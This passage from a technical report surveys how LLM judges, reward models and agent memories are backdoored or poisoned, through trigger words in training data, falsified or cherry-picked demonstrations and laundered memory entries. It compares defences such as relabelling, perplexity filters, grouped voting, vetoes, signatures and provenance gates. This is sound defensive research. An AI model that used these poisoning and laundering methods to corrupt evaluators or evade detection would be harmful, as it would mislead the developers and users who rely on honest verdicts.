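The experiments covered three levels of access to the training data. At the lowest level, the attacker posts web pages whose text may end up in a training set, but can't choose its label. At the second, a malicious annotator controls both the text and the label. At the highest, the attacker also chooses which examples to poison, as someone distributing an already poisoned model could. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter judge with a rare-word trigger in 10% of its training data.

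| Attacker's access | Answers given 5 out of 5: before, after | Comparisons won: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0%, 1.3% | 18.8%, 31.2% |
| Malicious annotator | 0%, 25.0% | 27.5%, 25.0% |
| Full access | 0%, 93.8% | 22.5%, 95.0% |

In comparisons, the chatbot won 25% of the time after the annotator's attack, slightly less often than before, so the attack did not succeed even partially. The kind of trigger also mattered, since triggers based on writing style or sentence structure failed in comparisons even with full access.

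An attacker with full access who poisoned 1% of the training data got the top score for 76.3% of the chatbot's answers, and poisoning 5% raised this to 95.0%. However, poisoning 1% also cut the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers from 45.0% to 22.5%, which a careful developer might notice. One per cent of this training set is about 1,000 examples, far more than most demonstration sets contain.

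The same method can create backdoors in safety filters. One filter classed unsafe prompts as safe 45.0% of the time before poisoning and 82.9% of the time afterward when the trigger was present, an increase of about 38 percentage points.

### Clean examples as a cure

Demonstrations can change a judge's verdicts, so honest ones might cancel a planted trigger. Tong and colleagues tested this by giving their poisoned judges five clean examples with written reasons. The results for comparisons follow.

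| Attacker's access during training | Clean accuracy: without examples, with examples | Attack success: without examples, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 65.0%, 82.5% | 31.2%, 32.5% |
| Malicious annotator | 43.8%, 73.8% | 25.0%, 27.5% |
| Full access | 53.8%, 85.0% | 95.0%, 93.8% |

In a test of 80 prompts, the examples raised the fully poisoned judge's correct verdicts without the trigger from 43 to 68, but reduced successful attacks only from 76 to 75. A developer who tested the judge only without the trigger would conclude that the examples had fixed it.

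The result fits the earlier hypothesis that a few examples rarely overturn a standard the judge learned firmly in training. Other explanations are possible, since the experiment did not measure the judge's internal scores.

When the judge gave marks out of five, clean examples reduced attack success in the fully poisoned judge from 93.8% to 75.0%, but they also reduced its agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers from 45.0% to 25.0%. In the malicious-annotator setting, they reduced attack success from 25.0% to zero and slightly improved agreement. Clean examples may therefore remove a weakly planted trigger, at least from a judge that gives marks.

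Changing the weights was more effective. Further training on clean data reduced the fully poisoned judge's rate from 93.8% to 6.3%. Averaging its weights with those of a second judge reduced the rate to zero for marks, but only from 95.0% to 58.8% for comparisons. Both judges were poisoned, so averaging with a clean judge might work better.

The trigger was hard to detect. The most sensitive detector flagged 93.8% of answers that contained the rare word, but also 82.5% of answers that did not.

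### How the three routes compare

| | Candidate | Demonstrations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Permission to submit text, and often many trial verdicts | Influence over the examples the judge reads | Influence over training data, or a way to distribute a poisoned model |
| How long the attack lasts | Usually one verdict | Until the developer replaces or stops using the examples | Until the developer retrains or replaces the judge |
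| Verdicts affected | Those on the attacker's own candidates | Potentially every verdict that uses the examples | Those on candidates that contain the trigger, wherever the judge is in use |
| What a reviewer could see | Instructions may be visible, but style changes look like ordinary writing | False verdicts may be visible, but cherry-picked examples look honest | Nothing in the judge's prompt, and often nothing unusual in ordinary tests |

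As with the altered rubrics, the damage from any of these attacks can outlast the judge if its verdicts are used to train another model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a trigger planted in a reward model can pass into the language model trained on its rewards. Replacing the reward model would not remove the trigger from the language model.

An outsider who wants one good verdict can get it most easily by writing the candidate. Demonstrations are more useful to someone who wants to change verdicts on other people's work, because those people don't have to include a trigger or otherwise cooperate. The attack also leaves no trace in the candidates. Maloyan and Namiot combined three filters that scan submitted text and still missed 19% to 42% of candidate attacks, depending on the type. Such filters would miss a demonstration attack unless the developer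 also ran them on the demonstrations.

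## Vetting examples and limiting their influence

A developer can protect the demonstrations themselves by checking each example, checking the set as a whole, or setting up the evaluator so that a few bad examples cannot determine a verdict. Most of the experiments described here tested these defences on text classifiers or on systems that answer from retrieved documents, and none tested them on an evaluator whose examples an attacker controlled.

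### Labelling the cases again

The most direct check for a false verdict is to have a second person judge the case without seeing the verdict, then compare their answers. If an attacker has changed the ibuprofen verdict to ACCEPT, a pharmacist who knows the house rule will answer REJECT.

Honest people also disagree, however. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* reports that two annotators agreed on 85% of the NExT-QA answers in its video experiment. Suppose reviewers of a judge's examples agree at the same rate, and one of 50 stored examples has a false verdict. The second reviewer will dispute about seven honest examples and has an 85% chance of disputing the false one, so only about one disputed example in ten is an attack. Deleting every disputed example would remove about a seventh of the honest ones, probably including borderline cases that the judge could learn the most from. An attacker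 can also falsify verdicts on borderline cases, where a dispute looks normal.

The reviewer also has to know the standard. A language model that saw only the pharmacy's instructions would probably accept both accurate drafts that name a dose, and therefore flag the two examples that convey the pharmacy's rule. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) describes a similar problem with training data, where defences that treat hard-to-learn samples as poison can also penalise difficult clean ones, including those from minority groups.

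A model may still be the best automatic reviewer of single examples. *MemPoison* (2026) compared defences for the memories of AI agents across ten models. Checks that used a judge model or cleaned each entry before storing it generally worked better than filters for anomalous or unpredictable text. However, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poison can get past thorough cleaning. It studied six defences for training data, including a reviewer model that had a full description of the attack.

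Relabelling doesn't protect against altered text whose verdict is still correct, such as the edited reviews in ICLPoison. It also fails to catch any cherry-picked examples, because an honest reviewer would give them the same verdicts.

### Filters for unnatural text

Perplexity filters look for text that is improbable under a language model. The model assigns each token a probability based on the text before it, and the filter averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The filter treats text with a high average as suspicious.

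He et al. measured this average for the film reviews they had edited with ICLPoison. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the examples, then measured Llama2-7B's accuracy again.

| Edit to the examples | Average surprise | Accuracy | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.48 | 88.6% | 83.1% |
| Near-synonyms | 6.66 | 18.5% | 52.1% |
| Changed characters | 7.45 | 26.8% | 60.2% |
| Added tokens | 7.75 | 20.4% | 80.2% |

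Rewriting undid most of the damage from added tokens, which contribute no meaning, but only about half of the damage from near-synonyms. A rewrite preserves the meaning of the altered words, even where that meaning differs from the original. Near-synonyms were also the least surprising of the three edits. The team reported only averages, so the share of edited examples that a filter would catch is unknown.

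Poисoned text can also be detectable because it is too predictable. To attack models that forecast events from news, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, added fake articles written by a language model to the news collection. The fakes were much more predictable than real news, and a filter for predictable text removed all of them while wrongly discarding 5% of real articles. When the researchers made the writing model choose its words more randomly, the filter caught only 31% of the fakes. The rest flipped 67% of the forecasts they could have flipped, compared with 74% when there was no filter. This kind of filter would work poorly for a judge, because a chatbot usually wrote the candidates in its honest examples too.

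How well vetting works depends heavily on the attack. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a perplexity filter missed 93% and 90% of the poisoned documents from two attacks but almost none from three attacks that used triggers. Some published results may also overstate how well defences work. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that the code for one common attack adds a prefix containing the target question to each poisoned passage, so a defence can score well by detecting the prefix.

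These filters have little to detect when the trigger is an ordinary sentence. In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested two cleaning methods against ICLAttack and a related attack. One deletes words that make the text less predictable, and the other translates the text into another language and back. The methods lowered attack success by only 3.5 and 3.1 percentage points on average. Cherry-picked examples are genuine text, so a filter has no basis for rejecting them.

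### Measuring what one example does

A developer can also remove each example in turn and see how the verdicts change:

effect of example i = s(x, y | C) − s(x, y | C without i)

Here, s is the judge's score for ACCEPT minus its score for REJECT. With eight examples and 50 test drafts, this takes nine runs per draft, or 450 verdicts. If removing one example lowers s from 1.5 to −2 for most drafts that name a dose, and removing any other example changes s by less than 0.3, the developer should look at that example first.

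An example's large effect doesn't prove that someone tampered with it. M.S. and colleagues selected examples for their strong influence on accuracy and used them to make models more accurate. The only example of a rejected dose in an honest set would also stand out.

A small effect also doesn't prove that an example is harmless. If an attacker has inserted three near-copies of a false example, deleting one leaves two that teach the same rule. Averaging over many random sets of examples helps, because some sets will omit all three, but it takes thousands of verdicts. M.S. and colleagues reduced the computation by training a small classifier on the examples' embeddings and calculating how much each example affected the classifier's errors. This needs only one inexpensive model call per example, but it measures influence on the classifier, not on the judge.

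Attribution can show which cherry-picked examples matter most, but checking those examples won't reveal the cherry-picking because their verdicts are all correct. To find the problem, the developer has to know what the selector left out.

### Balancing the verdicts

Some patterns appear only across the whole set of examples. The easiest to check is the proportion of accepts. Balanced examples kept the video judge's acceptance rate close to people's.

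The right acceptance rate does not mean the right verdicts. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the first balanced set, the judge and the people agreed on 118 of 200 NExT-QA answers. Two raters who accepted answers at random, at the same rates, would agree on about 101, so κ is only 0.17. Across the study, κ between the judge and the people ranged from 0.17 to 0.36, compared with 0.69 between the two annotators.

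A cherry-picker can also mislead with a balanced set, for example by choosing one that names the supplement maker's brand in every accepted draft and in no rejected one. The developer could balance the brand as well, but there are too many other features to balance them all. If a set has eight examples, four of them accepted, and each draft has even odds of having some feature, the chance that the feature exactly matches the verdicts or is the exact reverse of them is 2 in 256. With 100 unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is 54%, so honest sets often contain misleading patterns too.

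Another check looks for examples that contradict each other. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) does this for retrieved documents by linking every pair that disagrees and keeping the largest group in which no two are linked. It proves that malicious documents are unlikely to be kept if there are few enough of them. Applied to the pharmacy, the method would link an accepted dose to a rejected one. But if the attacker supplied most of the examples about doses, it would discard the pharmacist's. It can also miss cherry-picked examples, since they need not contradict anything.

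### Correcting the label prior

Instead of changing the examples, a developer can measure how far they tilt the judge towards one verdict and subtract the tilt. This is called label-prior calibration. In its original form, the developer runs the same prompt with a meaningless case, such as "N/A", in place of the candidate:

corrected score = s(candidate | C) − s(meaningless case | C)

Suppose accept-heavy examples lead the judge to give "N/A" an 80% probability of ACCEPT and a real draft 70%. In log-odds, these are 1.39 and 0.85. Subtracting the first from the second gives a corrected score of −0.54, or a 37% probability, so the judge now rejects the draft.

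*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* recommends this method but does not test it. The method seems well suited to a shift that affects all candidates equally, like b in the formula m + b > 0. It would probably miss a rule about one brand, because "N/A" doesn't mention the brand. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

### Repeated draws and held-out cases

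The study also recommends reporting the mean and standard deviation over at least four draws of examples, comparing the results with a run without examples, and checking the judge's decisions against people's in each new domain. Its experiments show why a single draw is unreliable, but didn't test whether these steps would stop an attacker.

If software draws the examples at random from the full pool, a cherry-picker loses their main advantage, which is control over the selection. Someone who can only recommend a favourite set then has no influence. Random draws do not help if the attacker has already removed the counterexamples from the pool, and a poisoned example that remains there can turn up in several draws.

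A held-out test checks the judge's verdicts directly. The developer gives the judge its examples, runs it on cases that weren't used to choose those examples, and compares its verdicts with the known answers. The cases must come from the domain where the judge will be used, since the altered rubrics passed tests in one domain and failed in another.

Random test cases can miss an attack that targets a single subject. If 1% of drafts mention the supplement maker's brand, 200 random drafts will include about two that do, and there is a 13% chance that they include none. Twenty drafts chosen because they mention the brand and deserve rejection would be far more informative. If the attack makes the judge accept 60% of such drafts, it would accept about twelve of them.

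The developer has to guess which subject an attack targets. One test that needs no human labels is to replace the brand in a draft with a competitor's and see whether the judge's verdict changes. The developer could run this test automatically for every brand, topic and customer group that appears in the examples. It checks what the judge learned, so it can detect cherry-picking even when every example is genuine. It would still miss a rare trigger phrase that nobody thought to try. The people who supply examples should not see the test cases, because an attacker who has them can search for a demonstration set that passes.

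### Diluting bad examples with clean ones

ICLShield adds trusted examples to a suspect set without trying to identify the bad ones. Ren and colleagues assume, as in the earlier calculation about the brand rule, that a model weighs the intended rule against the attacker's:

odds of the intended rule ∝ prior odds × (evidence from poisoned examples) × (evidence from clean examples)

The developer can't change the first two terms but can increase the third. Not every clean example helps. In the pharmacy, a rejected draft that names the brand contradicts the brand rule, but an accepted one fits it. ICLShield therefore picks half of its additions for their similarity to the suspect set, since these may resemble the trigger. The other half are examples whose correct label the model already predicts with high confidence. In one test, most of the benefit came from the first six additions.

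The table gives some of the results against ICLAttack.

| Model and task | Attack success: before, after | Accuracy without the trigger: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, film reviews | 92.2%, 36.0% | 78.3%, 77.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 47.6%, 17.2% | 94.7%, 94.4% |
| OPT-66B, film reviews | 100%, 76.4% | 87.6%, 68.6% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, news topics | 20.4%, 9.3% | 69.1%, 51.9% |
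| GPT-4o, film reviews | 7.2%, 3.9% | 98.4%, 98.3% |

ICLShield lowered attack success by an average of 29.1 points across all its tests, but it also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy on some models. The main experiments did not include an attacker who knew about the defence and chose examples to counter it. GPT-4o largely resisted the attack even without ICLShield, which is further reason to doubt that ICLAttack's high success rates apply to current judges.

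A developer who has enough trusted examples could use those and discard the suspect ones. Mixing the two makes sense when the suspect examples may contain a standard that the trusted ones lack, such as one customer's taste. But mixing weakens an unusual honest standard just as it weakens an attack.

### Voting over groups of examples

Grouped voting lets the developer prove a limit on what a few bad examples can do. With 15 examples, the developer could divide them into five groups of three, run the judge once with each group, and take the majority verdict. A bad example can affect only its own group's vote.

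If all five groups vote REJECT and an attacker takes over two of them, the result is 3–2 and the verdict survives. A 4–1 vote survives the loss of one group but not two, and a 3–2 vote survives none. In general, a vote of a to b survives k corrupted groups if:

a − b > 2k

The factor of 2 arises because a corrupted group removes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. The proof does not depend on what the bad examples contain, so it covers false verdicts, triggers and altered text, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

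The guarantee requires a fixed grouping. If the software fills groups in order, an attacker who inserts one example at the top of the list shifts all the others and may change every group. Assigning each example to a group by a fixed identifier avoids this. The verdicts must also be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same answer. Even without an attack, 12% of the forecasts from one of Lu and Zhang's forecasters changed sides between two runs.

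The guarantee depends on how many groups are corrupted, not on the proportion of bad examples. Three bad examples out of 15, one in each of three groups, could overturn a unanimous vote. If the attacker can't choose their positions, they have a 59% chance of landing in three different groups. Smaller groups are safer, but each gives the judge fewer examples to learn from.

| Groups | Examples in each | Bad examples a unanimous vote always survives |
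|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 |

Small groups also steer the judge less. If six of the pharmacy's 15 examples name a dose, a random group of three has an 18% chance of including none of them, in which case its vote will reflect the judge's default standard. A group of three also can't contain equal numbers of accepts and rejects, so each group could shift the judge's threshold, as happened with the video judge. Five groups of four would avoid this imbalance but require 20 examples.

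Voting also overrides honest minorities. If three of the 15 examples come from customers who want more detail and all three are in one group, that group will lose every vote 4–1.

Grouped voting does not protect against cherry-picking if the attacker selected the whole set of examples, because every group then consists of the attacker's choices. If the attacker selected only a few examples, grouped voting limits their influence just as it limits that of poisoned examples.

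### Results from published voting defences

The method comes from work on training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains a separate model on each part of a dataset and combines their predictions by vote, on the assumption that only a small share of the data is poisoned.

Researchers have since applied it to examples in a model's input, originally to protect privacy. According to *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (2025), a method called DP-ICL gives a model separate sets of examples and adds random noise when combining the answers, so that the output reveals little about any one example. In its simplest form, this kind of privacy guarantee also limits what a changed example can do:

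P(verdict | changed set) ≤ e^ε × P(verdict | original set)

With ε = 1, changing one example could raise a 10% chance of acceptance to at most 27%. Changing two could raise it to 74%, so the protection weakens quickly as the number of changed examples grows.

The most detailed results for language models concern retrieved documents. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B answer multiple-choice questions from each of ten web passages separately and then vote. It answered 81% of the questions correctly. For 71%, they could prove that the answer would still be correct whatever an attacker put in one of the passages. No guarantee is possible once the attacker controls five of the ten. The ten short runs took 1.6 times as long as one run on all ten passages, though the method took up to 3.65 times as long on other tasks. On a short-answer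 task, grouping the passages in threes improved accuracy without an attack but weakened the guarantees.

Lu and Zhang tested what happens when the attacker gains a majority. Their forecaster made a separate forecast from each article, plus one from no article, and took the median. With this defence, a single fake article flipped 18% of the forecasts it could have flipped, compared with 56% without it. When five of the roughly seven forecasts came from fake articles, the rate was 52%, compared with 74% without the defence.

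The forecaster's relevance filter made this worse because it rated the fakes higher than real articles, so a stricter filter removed more real articles than fakes. On average, the fakes took 3.7 of five places under the strict filter and 4.1 of ten under the looser one. MemAlign also retrieves only a few similar examples, so retrieval alone might give an attacker a majority of the votes.

For labelled examples, the closest results come from image recognition. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) tested classifiers that learn five new categories from ten labelled images of each. On one dataset, partition voting classified 88% of test images correctly. It could guarantee a correct answer for 86% of them if the attacker altered one example, 60% if the attacker altered three, and none if the attacker altered five. With three altered examples, the paper's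 own method, LeFCert, could guarantee a correct answer for 96%. Each figure comes from only 50 test images.

LeFCert compares a new image with each category's examples and ignores the most extreme distances. It also compares the image with a written description of the category, which the attacker can't change. The guarantee still falls to zero when the attacker controls five examples, half of those in a category. A judge's equivalent of the written description would be a rubric that the people supplying examples can't edit.

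These guarantees describe the worst case, and actual attacks often do less damage. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested a vote among 20 models, each trained on a separate part of the preference data, after an attacker had altered 10% of that data. In one case, the vote reduced attack success from 35.7% to 1.5%. Most of the 20 parts probably contained some poison, so the vote gave more protection than the partition could guarantee. Voting may not protect a judge's examples as well, since one bad example has far more weight in a group of three than among thousands of training comparisons.

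The groups can also be wrong at the same time because they share one judge. Using different models would help to the extent that their errors are independent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) explains that larger committees become more accurate under this condition.

### Limits that examples cannot override

When an attacker controls most of the examples, the only protection is something the examples cannot change, such as the judge's verdict from the original instructions alone. Xiang and colleagues did something similar when generating longer texts. If the documents did not clearly favour one next word, the system used the word the model would have produced without them.

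A judge could follow its five groups only when at least four agree, and otherwise use the verdict it reaches without examples. The table shows how many groups an attacker would have to take over.

| Honest vote | To win a simple majority | To trigger the fallback | To win despite the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4–1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3–2 | 1 | Already triggered | 2 |

The fallback makes it harder for an attacker to impose a new verdict but easier to switch off the examples, so whether it helps depends on what the attacker wants. For example, the pharmacy's instructions don't mention doses, so an attacker who wants the judge to accept drafts that name a correct dose would probably only have to trigger the fallback.

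A veto avoids that problem for the worst outcomes. The developer runs a second judge that, like CAPTURE's risk classifier, never sees the material an attacker might have planted, and accepts a draft only if both judges do:

final verdict = ACCEPT only if J(x, y | C) = ACCEPT and J₀(x, y) = ACCEPT

J₀ could check only for dangerous doses. An attacker can't use examples to get a draft past J₀, however many they control, but they could still write a draft that deceives both judges. In a system like MemAlign, J₀ must use the original instructions and not the guidelines drawn from feedback, because an attacker's feedback could change those too. A sudden rise in vetoes would also be a useful warning that something in the examples had changed.

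For a reward model, the cap on the influence of examples suggested earlier could take this form:

final score = s₀ + (s_C − s₀, limited to the range −c to c)

Here s₀ is the score without examples, s_C is the score with them, and c is the largest change allowed. The formula assumes that the reward model gives sensible scores without examples, which may not be true of a model like ICRM, whose training always included at least one example.

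The veto can stop examples from making the judge accept dangerous drafts, but not from making it reject good ones, because a rejection by the first judge is final. The developer could send a pharmacist every draft that the first judge rejects and J₀ accepts. In this pharmacy, however, those drafts would include every safe one that names a dose, so staff would spend much of their time confirming the house rule.

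## Provenance, and how the defences compare

Vetting and voting use only the examples themselves, so they can't distinguish a reader who likes one-line answers and submits ten examples from a rival who submits the same ten. To tell the two apart, a developer needs provenance, which is a record of who supplied each demonstration, when they supplied it, and what has happened to it since. Researchers have tested provenance defences on AI agents' memories and on comments attached to a case, but not on an evaluator whose demonstrations an attacker controlled.

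### What a source record contains

The table shows what a useful record might hold for one of the pharmacy's examples.

| Field | Example | What it lets the developer check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The head pharmacist's account, taken from the login | Whether this person may set the standard |
| Time | 3 March, 14:10, by the server's clock | Whether a thief controlled the account at the time |
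| Original case | The question and draft, exactly as the chatbot logged them | Whether anyone has altered the text |
| Verdict | REJECT, under version 2 of the house rules | Whether the rules have changed since |
| Later edits | Every change, with its author and time | Who changed a verdict, and from what |
| Approval | A second pharmacist's account | Whether one person could have added the example alone |
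| Selection | The pool of 40 drafts and the rule for drawing from it | Whether someone cherry-picked the set |

Records of individual examples can't reveal cherry-picking. But if a company publishes its pool of candidate examples and fixes the random draw before it sees any scores, outsiders can repeat the draw and check that they get the same eight examples.

The developer should also record which examples the judge read for each verdict. MemAlign retrieves different examples for different cases, so without this record nobody could work out which verdicts a bad example had affected.

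### Stated and authenticated sources

A stated source is whatever the person submitting an example wrote in the source field, while an authenticated source is based on something that person had to prove, usually by logging in. In MLflow, the source is set in the code that logs the feedback, and the guide to collecting feedback describes no step that checks it against the account making the call. A record submitted without a source isn't necessarily marked as doubtful either. According to notes in MLflow's code, a human-provided correct answer with no source gets the identifier "default" and the type "HUMAN".

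Some sample code relies on these stated sources. The code in an older Databricks guide, *Align judges with humans*, keeps a trace for alignment only if it has both a verdict from the judge and feedback of the type "HUMAN". In the current guide, Databricks tests an aligned judge against the first "HUMAN" verdict on each trace. Someone who can log false verdicts under that type could therefore corrupt both the examples used to align the judge and the test meant to catch the problem.

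A safer server would fill in the source from the login and ignore any source the caller supplied. If a developer imports old labels in bulk, the record should name the account that ran the import and keep the claimed annotator in a separate field.

### Permissions, signatures and logs

Write permissions control who can add or change an example. According to MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, since version 3.17 a developer can grant access to assessments separately from access to the experiment that contains them. Before that, access to the experiment gave access to everything inside it. The pharmacy could now let engineers read traces without letting them log verdicts. But permissions fail if the server doesn't enforce them, as in the flaw that let any logged-in MLflow user add assessments.

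Digital signatures still reveal tampering if someone gets past the server's permissions. The pharmacist's software holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the whole record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing it requires the secret key. If an intruder changes REJECT to ACCEPT in the database, the signature no longer matches the record.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every entry in an agent's memory and discards any whose signature fails verification. The paper compares signatures alone with a fuller system that also tracks which earlier entries each new entry draws on.

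| Attack on the agent's memory | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and source tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries with a trigger, from an unregistered writer | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Bad entries that arrive by a permitted route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent's own summary of a hostile document | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

The test used fixed scripts instead of a live model, so it shows which attacks each rule covers, but not how often they would work in practice. There is little evidence from live models. A hostile document led GPT-5.3-Codex to take the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in none with it.

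A signature can't reveal that someone has deleted an example. An append-only log can, because each new entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint of everything before it:

hₙ = hash(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters or removes entry 2 of 50, every later fingerprint changes, and anyone who kept a copy of the final fingerprint, h₅₀, can detect the change. Ouyang and Hou's system deletes a log entry by adding a marker that gives the reason, and it keeps the original entry. If an attacker removed both of the pharmacy's examples that name a dose, this kind of log would show the removal.

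MLflow's ordinary functions keep less history. Updating feedback changes it in place. Overriding it keeps the original but marks it as invalid, and deleting the override makes the original valid again. Someone with permission to delete feedback could therefore remove a pharmacist's correction and restore the judge's mistake.

Logs help after an attack but don't stop one. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) presents a four-part memory defence, including a log, and tests it with each part removed in turn. Removing the log changed neither the attack success rate nor the agent's usefulness.

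### Removing what a compromised source contributed

If a thief takes over a pharmacist's account on 3 March, a developer with a full record can find every example supplied, edited or approved from the account after that date and have MemAlign forget them, while keeping the pharmacist's earlier work. The developer then reruns the judge on every case where it had read one of those examples and corrects the verdicts that change. If another model was trained on the old verdicts, it may need retraining too.

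This requires authenticated sources. If sources were only stated, the thief could have logged bad examples under several names, and the search would have missed them. The thief could also have used an honest colleague's name, leading the developer to delete good examples along with the bad.

### When a summary hides its source

MemAlign's written guidelines don't show whose comments they came from. Louck describes the same problem in agents and calls it laundering. An agent reads a hostile web page and saves a note in its own words, and the note then looks like the agent's own work. An attacker can also get a trusted tool to repeat the hostile text, or plant several copies of it so that they seem to confirm one another.

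Ouyang and Hou's answer is to pass distrust from sources to summaries. Each entry has a level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry gets:

level = the highest level among its sources whose link to it is stronger than τ

The rule fails if the system underestimates a link. In one simulation, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each further summary makes the next link 30% weaker. The fifth link has a strength of 0.22, so with τ at 0.3 the warning disappears. If no link exceeds τ, the entry counts as trusted.

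Two studies reached opposite results, partly because they tracked sources differently. In Ouyang and Hou's main test, everything the agent had just read counted as a source at full strength, and source tracking blocked every summary. Louck tested a version in which rewording could break the link to a source. Laundering attacks succeeded 47% of the time against that version, and 68% of the time against a defence that scored how trustworthy each memory's content looked.

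Louck's own system assigns text a trust level when it first arrives, and later rewording never raises that level. Untrusted text can lead to an action such as a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm the details or the user approves that specific payment. Across eight models, all 192 attempts by each laundering route failed, and the agents could still carry out legitimate actions confirmed by trusted sources. The system assumes that the initial trust level is correct. It also controls only actions, and biased answers remained common under every defence. Because a judge's verdict is more like an answer than a payment, these results are only weak evidence that the system would protect judges.

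The approval rule might transfer better. The pharmacy could require two pharmacists to approve an example before it enters C, so that an attacker couldn't add one with a single stolen account. Applying distrust to guidelines is harder. If MemAlign extracts seven guidelines from 50 pieces of feedback and one of the 50 is untrusted, a cautious rule would treat all seven as untrusted unless the system had recorded which feedback produced which guideline. MLflow's guide doesn't explain what happens to a guideline based on several people's feedback when a developer removes only some of that feedback.

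Asking a model to keep track of sources is unreliable. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed assistants not to form memories from outside documents. The best-tuned instructions cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored false memories about the user's preferences and behaviour to 6%, but an attack adapted to them raised it to 65%. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a defence that relies on the platform's metadata rather than what the summary's wording suggests about its source.

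### Ranking examples by trust

A system with a record of its sources can give some priority over others. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on an agent's memory by adding plainly worded false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's account. These statements made up 1.2% of the memory but cut the agent's accuracy on a set of questions from 85% to 30%. A four-stage content filter blocked none of the 360 false statements, which contained no instructions or odd wording for it to detect.

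The system also ranked memories by a mix of similarity to the question and trust in the channel they came through. At the default setting, the trust term made no measurable difference, because it could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175, and imitating the wording of the questions had raised the false statements' similarity by 0.32. A stronger trust term raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted material was harmless. But when the true answers also came through untrusted channels, the stronger term excluded all of them, and accuracy fell to 4%.

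A pharmacy that learned from its customers' feedback would face the same choice. Trusting only staff would keep out hostile customers, but it would also lose what honest customers know and the staff don't. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many places untrusted material can take instead of lowering its score, but has not built this. In MemAlign, the developer could allow each contributor at most one of the five retrieved examples, so that no single attacker could fill all five.

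### The Provenance Gate for typed decision models

A stricter approach is to ignore unauthorised text altogether. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) tested this approach on typed decision models, which take a case and a fixed question and return only a probability, one of several named options, or a score. They mainly tested Jev, the decision model that forged verdicts had partly misled in the phishing tests.

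The attacker could add up to ten short comments to a case, each labelled as external, but could not state any new fact about it. For example, one review called a film "best enjoyed by frat boys", and two comments that read this as praise moved Jev's rating from negative to neutral. Comments that add no facts don't change the right answer, so every correct decision they reverse becomes an error. One language model wrote the comments, another rejected any that added facts, and a search used Jev's scores to find the most effective ones.

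The attack reversed 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions (35%) and 47% to 67% of the correct decisions by five other models. Jev was most vulnerable on questions that required judging a long story as a whole, where 44 of 67 decisions changed, compared with 31 of 149 on the other tasks. The most effective comments proposed a different reading of the question's criterion. Demonstrations can do the same, so the result is relevant to judges, although these comments discussed the case being decided and demonstrations describe other cases.

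The defence, called the Provenance Gate, divides the added text into entries from authorised sources and all others. It returns this decision:

final decision = M(record + authorised entries, question)

The application also runs the model with all the comments included, and the gate reports a possible attack if the decisions differ. When the researchers replayed the 75 successful attacks, the gate blocked all of them, while four defences that used warnings or markers in the prompt each blocked between 31 and 43.

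The perfect score follows from the design, because unauthorised comments never reach the run that produces the final decision. The proof assumes that the application labels every source correctly and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The defence would not stop a hostile entry from a compromised authorised source. A useful comment from an outsider would also have no effect unless an authorised reviewer adopted it.

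The gate does not currently cover demonstrations. Wang, Chi and Jiang suggest extending it to judges but did not test this. A developer could run the judge once with all its examples and once with only the authorised ones, return the second verdict, and investigate any difference. This would protect the verdict no better than deleting the unauthorised examples, but it would show which verdicts those examples had changed.

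One of the gate's checks would also misfire. When authorised entries change a decision, the gate prompts the model to report whether they changed the facts or the question's criterion, and refers changes of criterion to a person. The pharmacy's examples are meant to convey a criterion, so this check could flag an honest example whenever that example changed a decision as intended.

### Comparing the defences

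Even a perfect provenance record doesn't show that an example is correct or representative. If a pharmacist falsifies the ibuprofen verdict, or a thief falsifies it from the pharmacist's account, the signature is still valid. Four genuine examples selected to mislead the judge would also have valid signatures.

The table compares provenance with the defences in the previous section. "Tested on evaluators" means someone measured the effect on a judge's or reward model's own demonstrations, with or without an attacker. "Tested elsewhere" covers other tasks, such as classification and agent memory.

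| Problem | Vetting | Limited influence | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False verdicts | A reviewer who knows the standard can catch clear cases, but a content filter missed all 360 false memories (tested elsewhere) | Voting works while the attacker reaches only a few groups (tested elsewhere) | Can favour trusted suppliers, but may shut out honest outsiders (tested elsewhere) |
| Triggers | Two cleaning methods cut attack success by less than 4 points (tested elsewhere) | Adding clean examples cut it by 29 points on average (tested elsewhere) | Signatures block triggers from unregistered suppliers only (tested elsewhere) |
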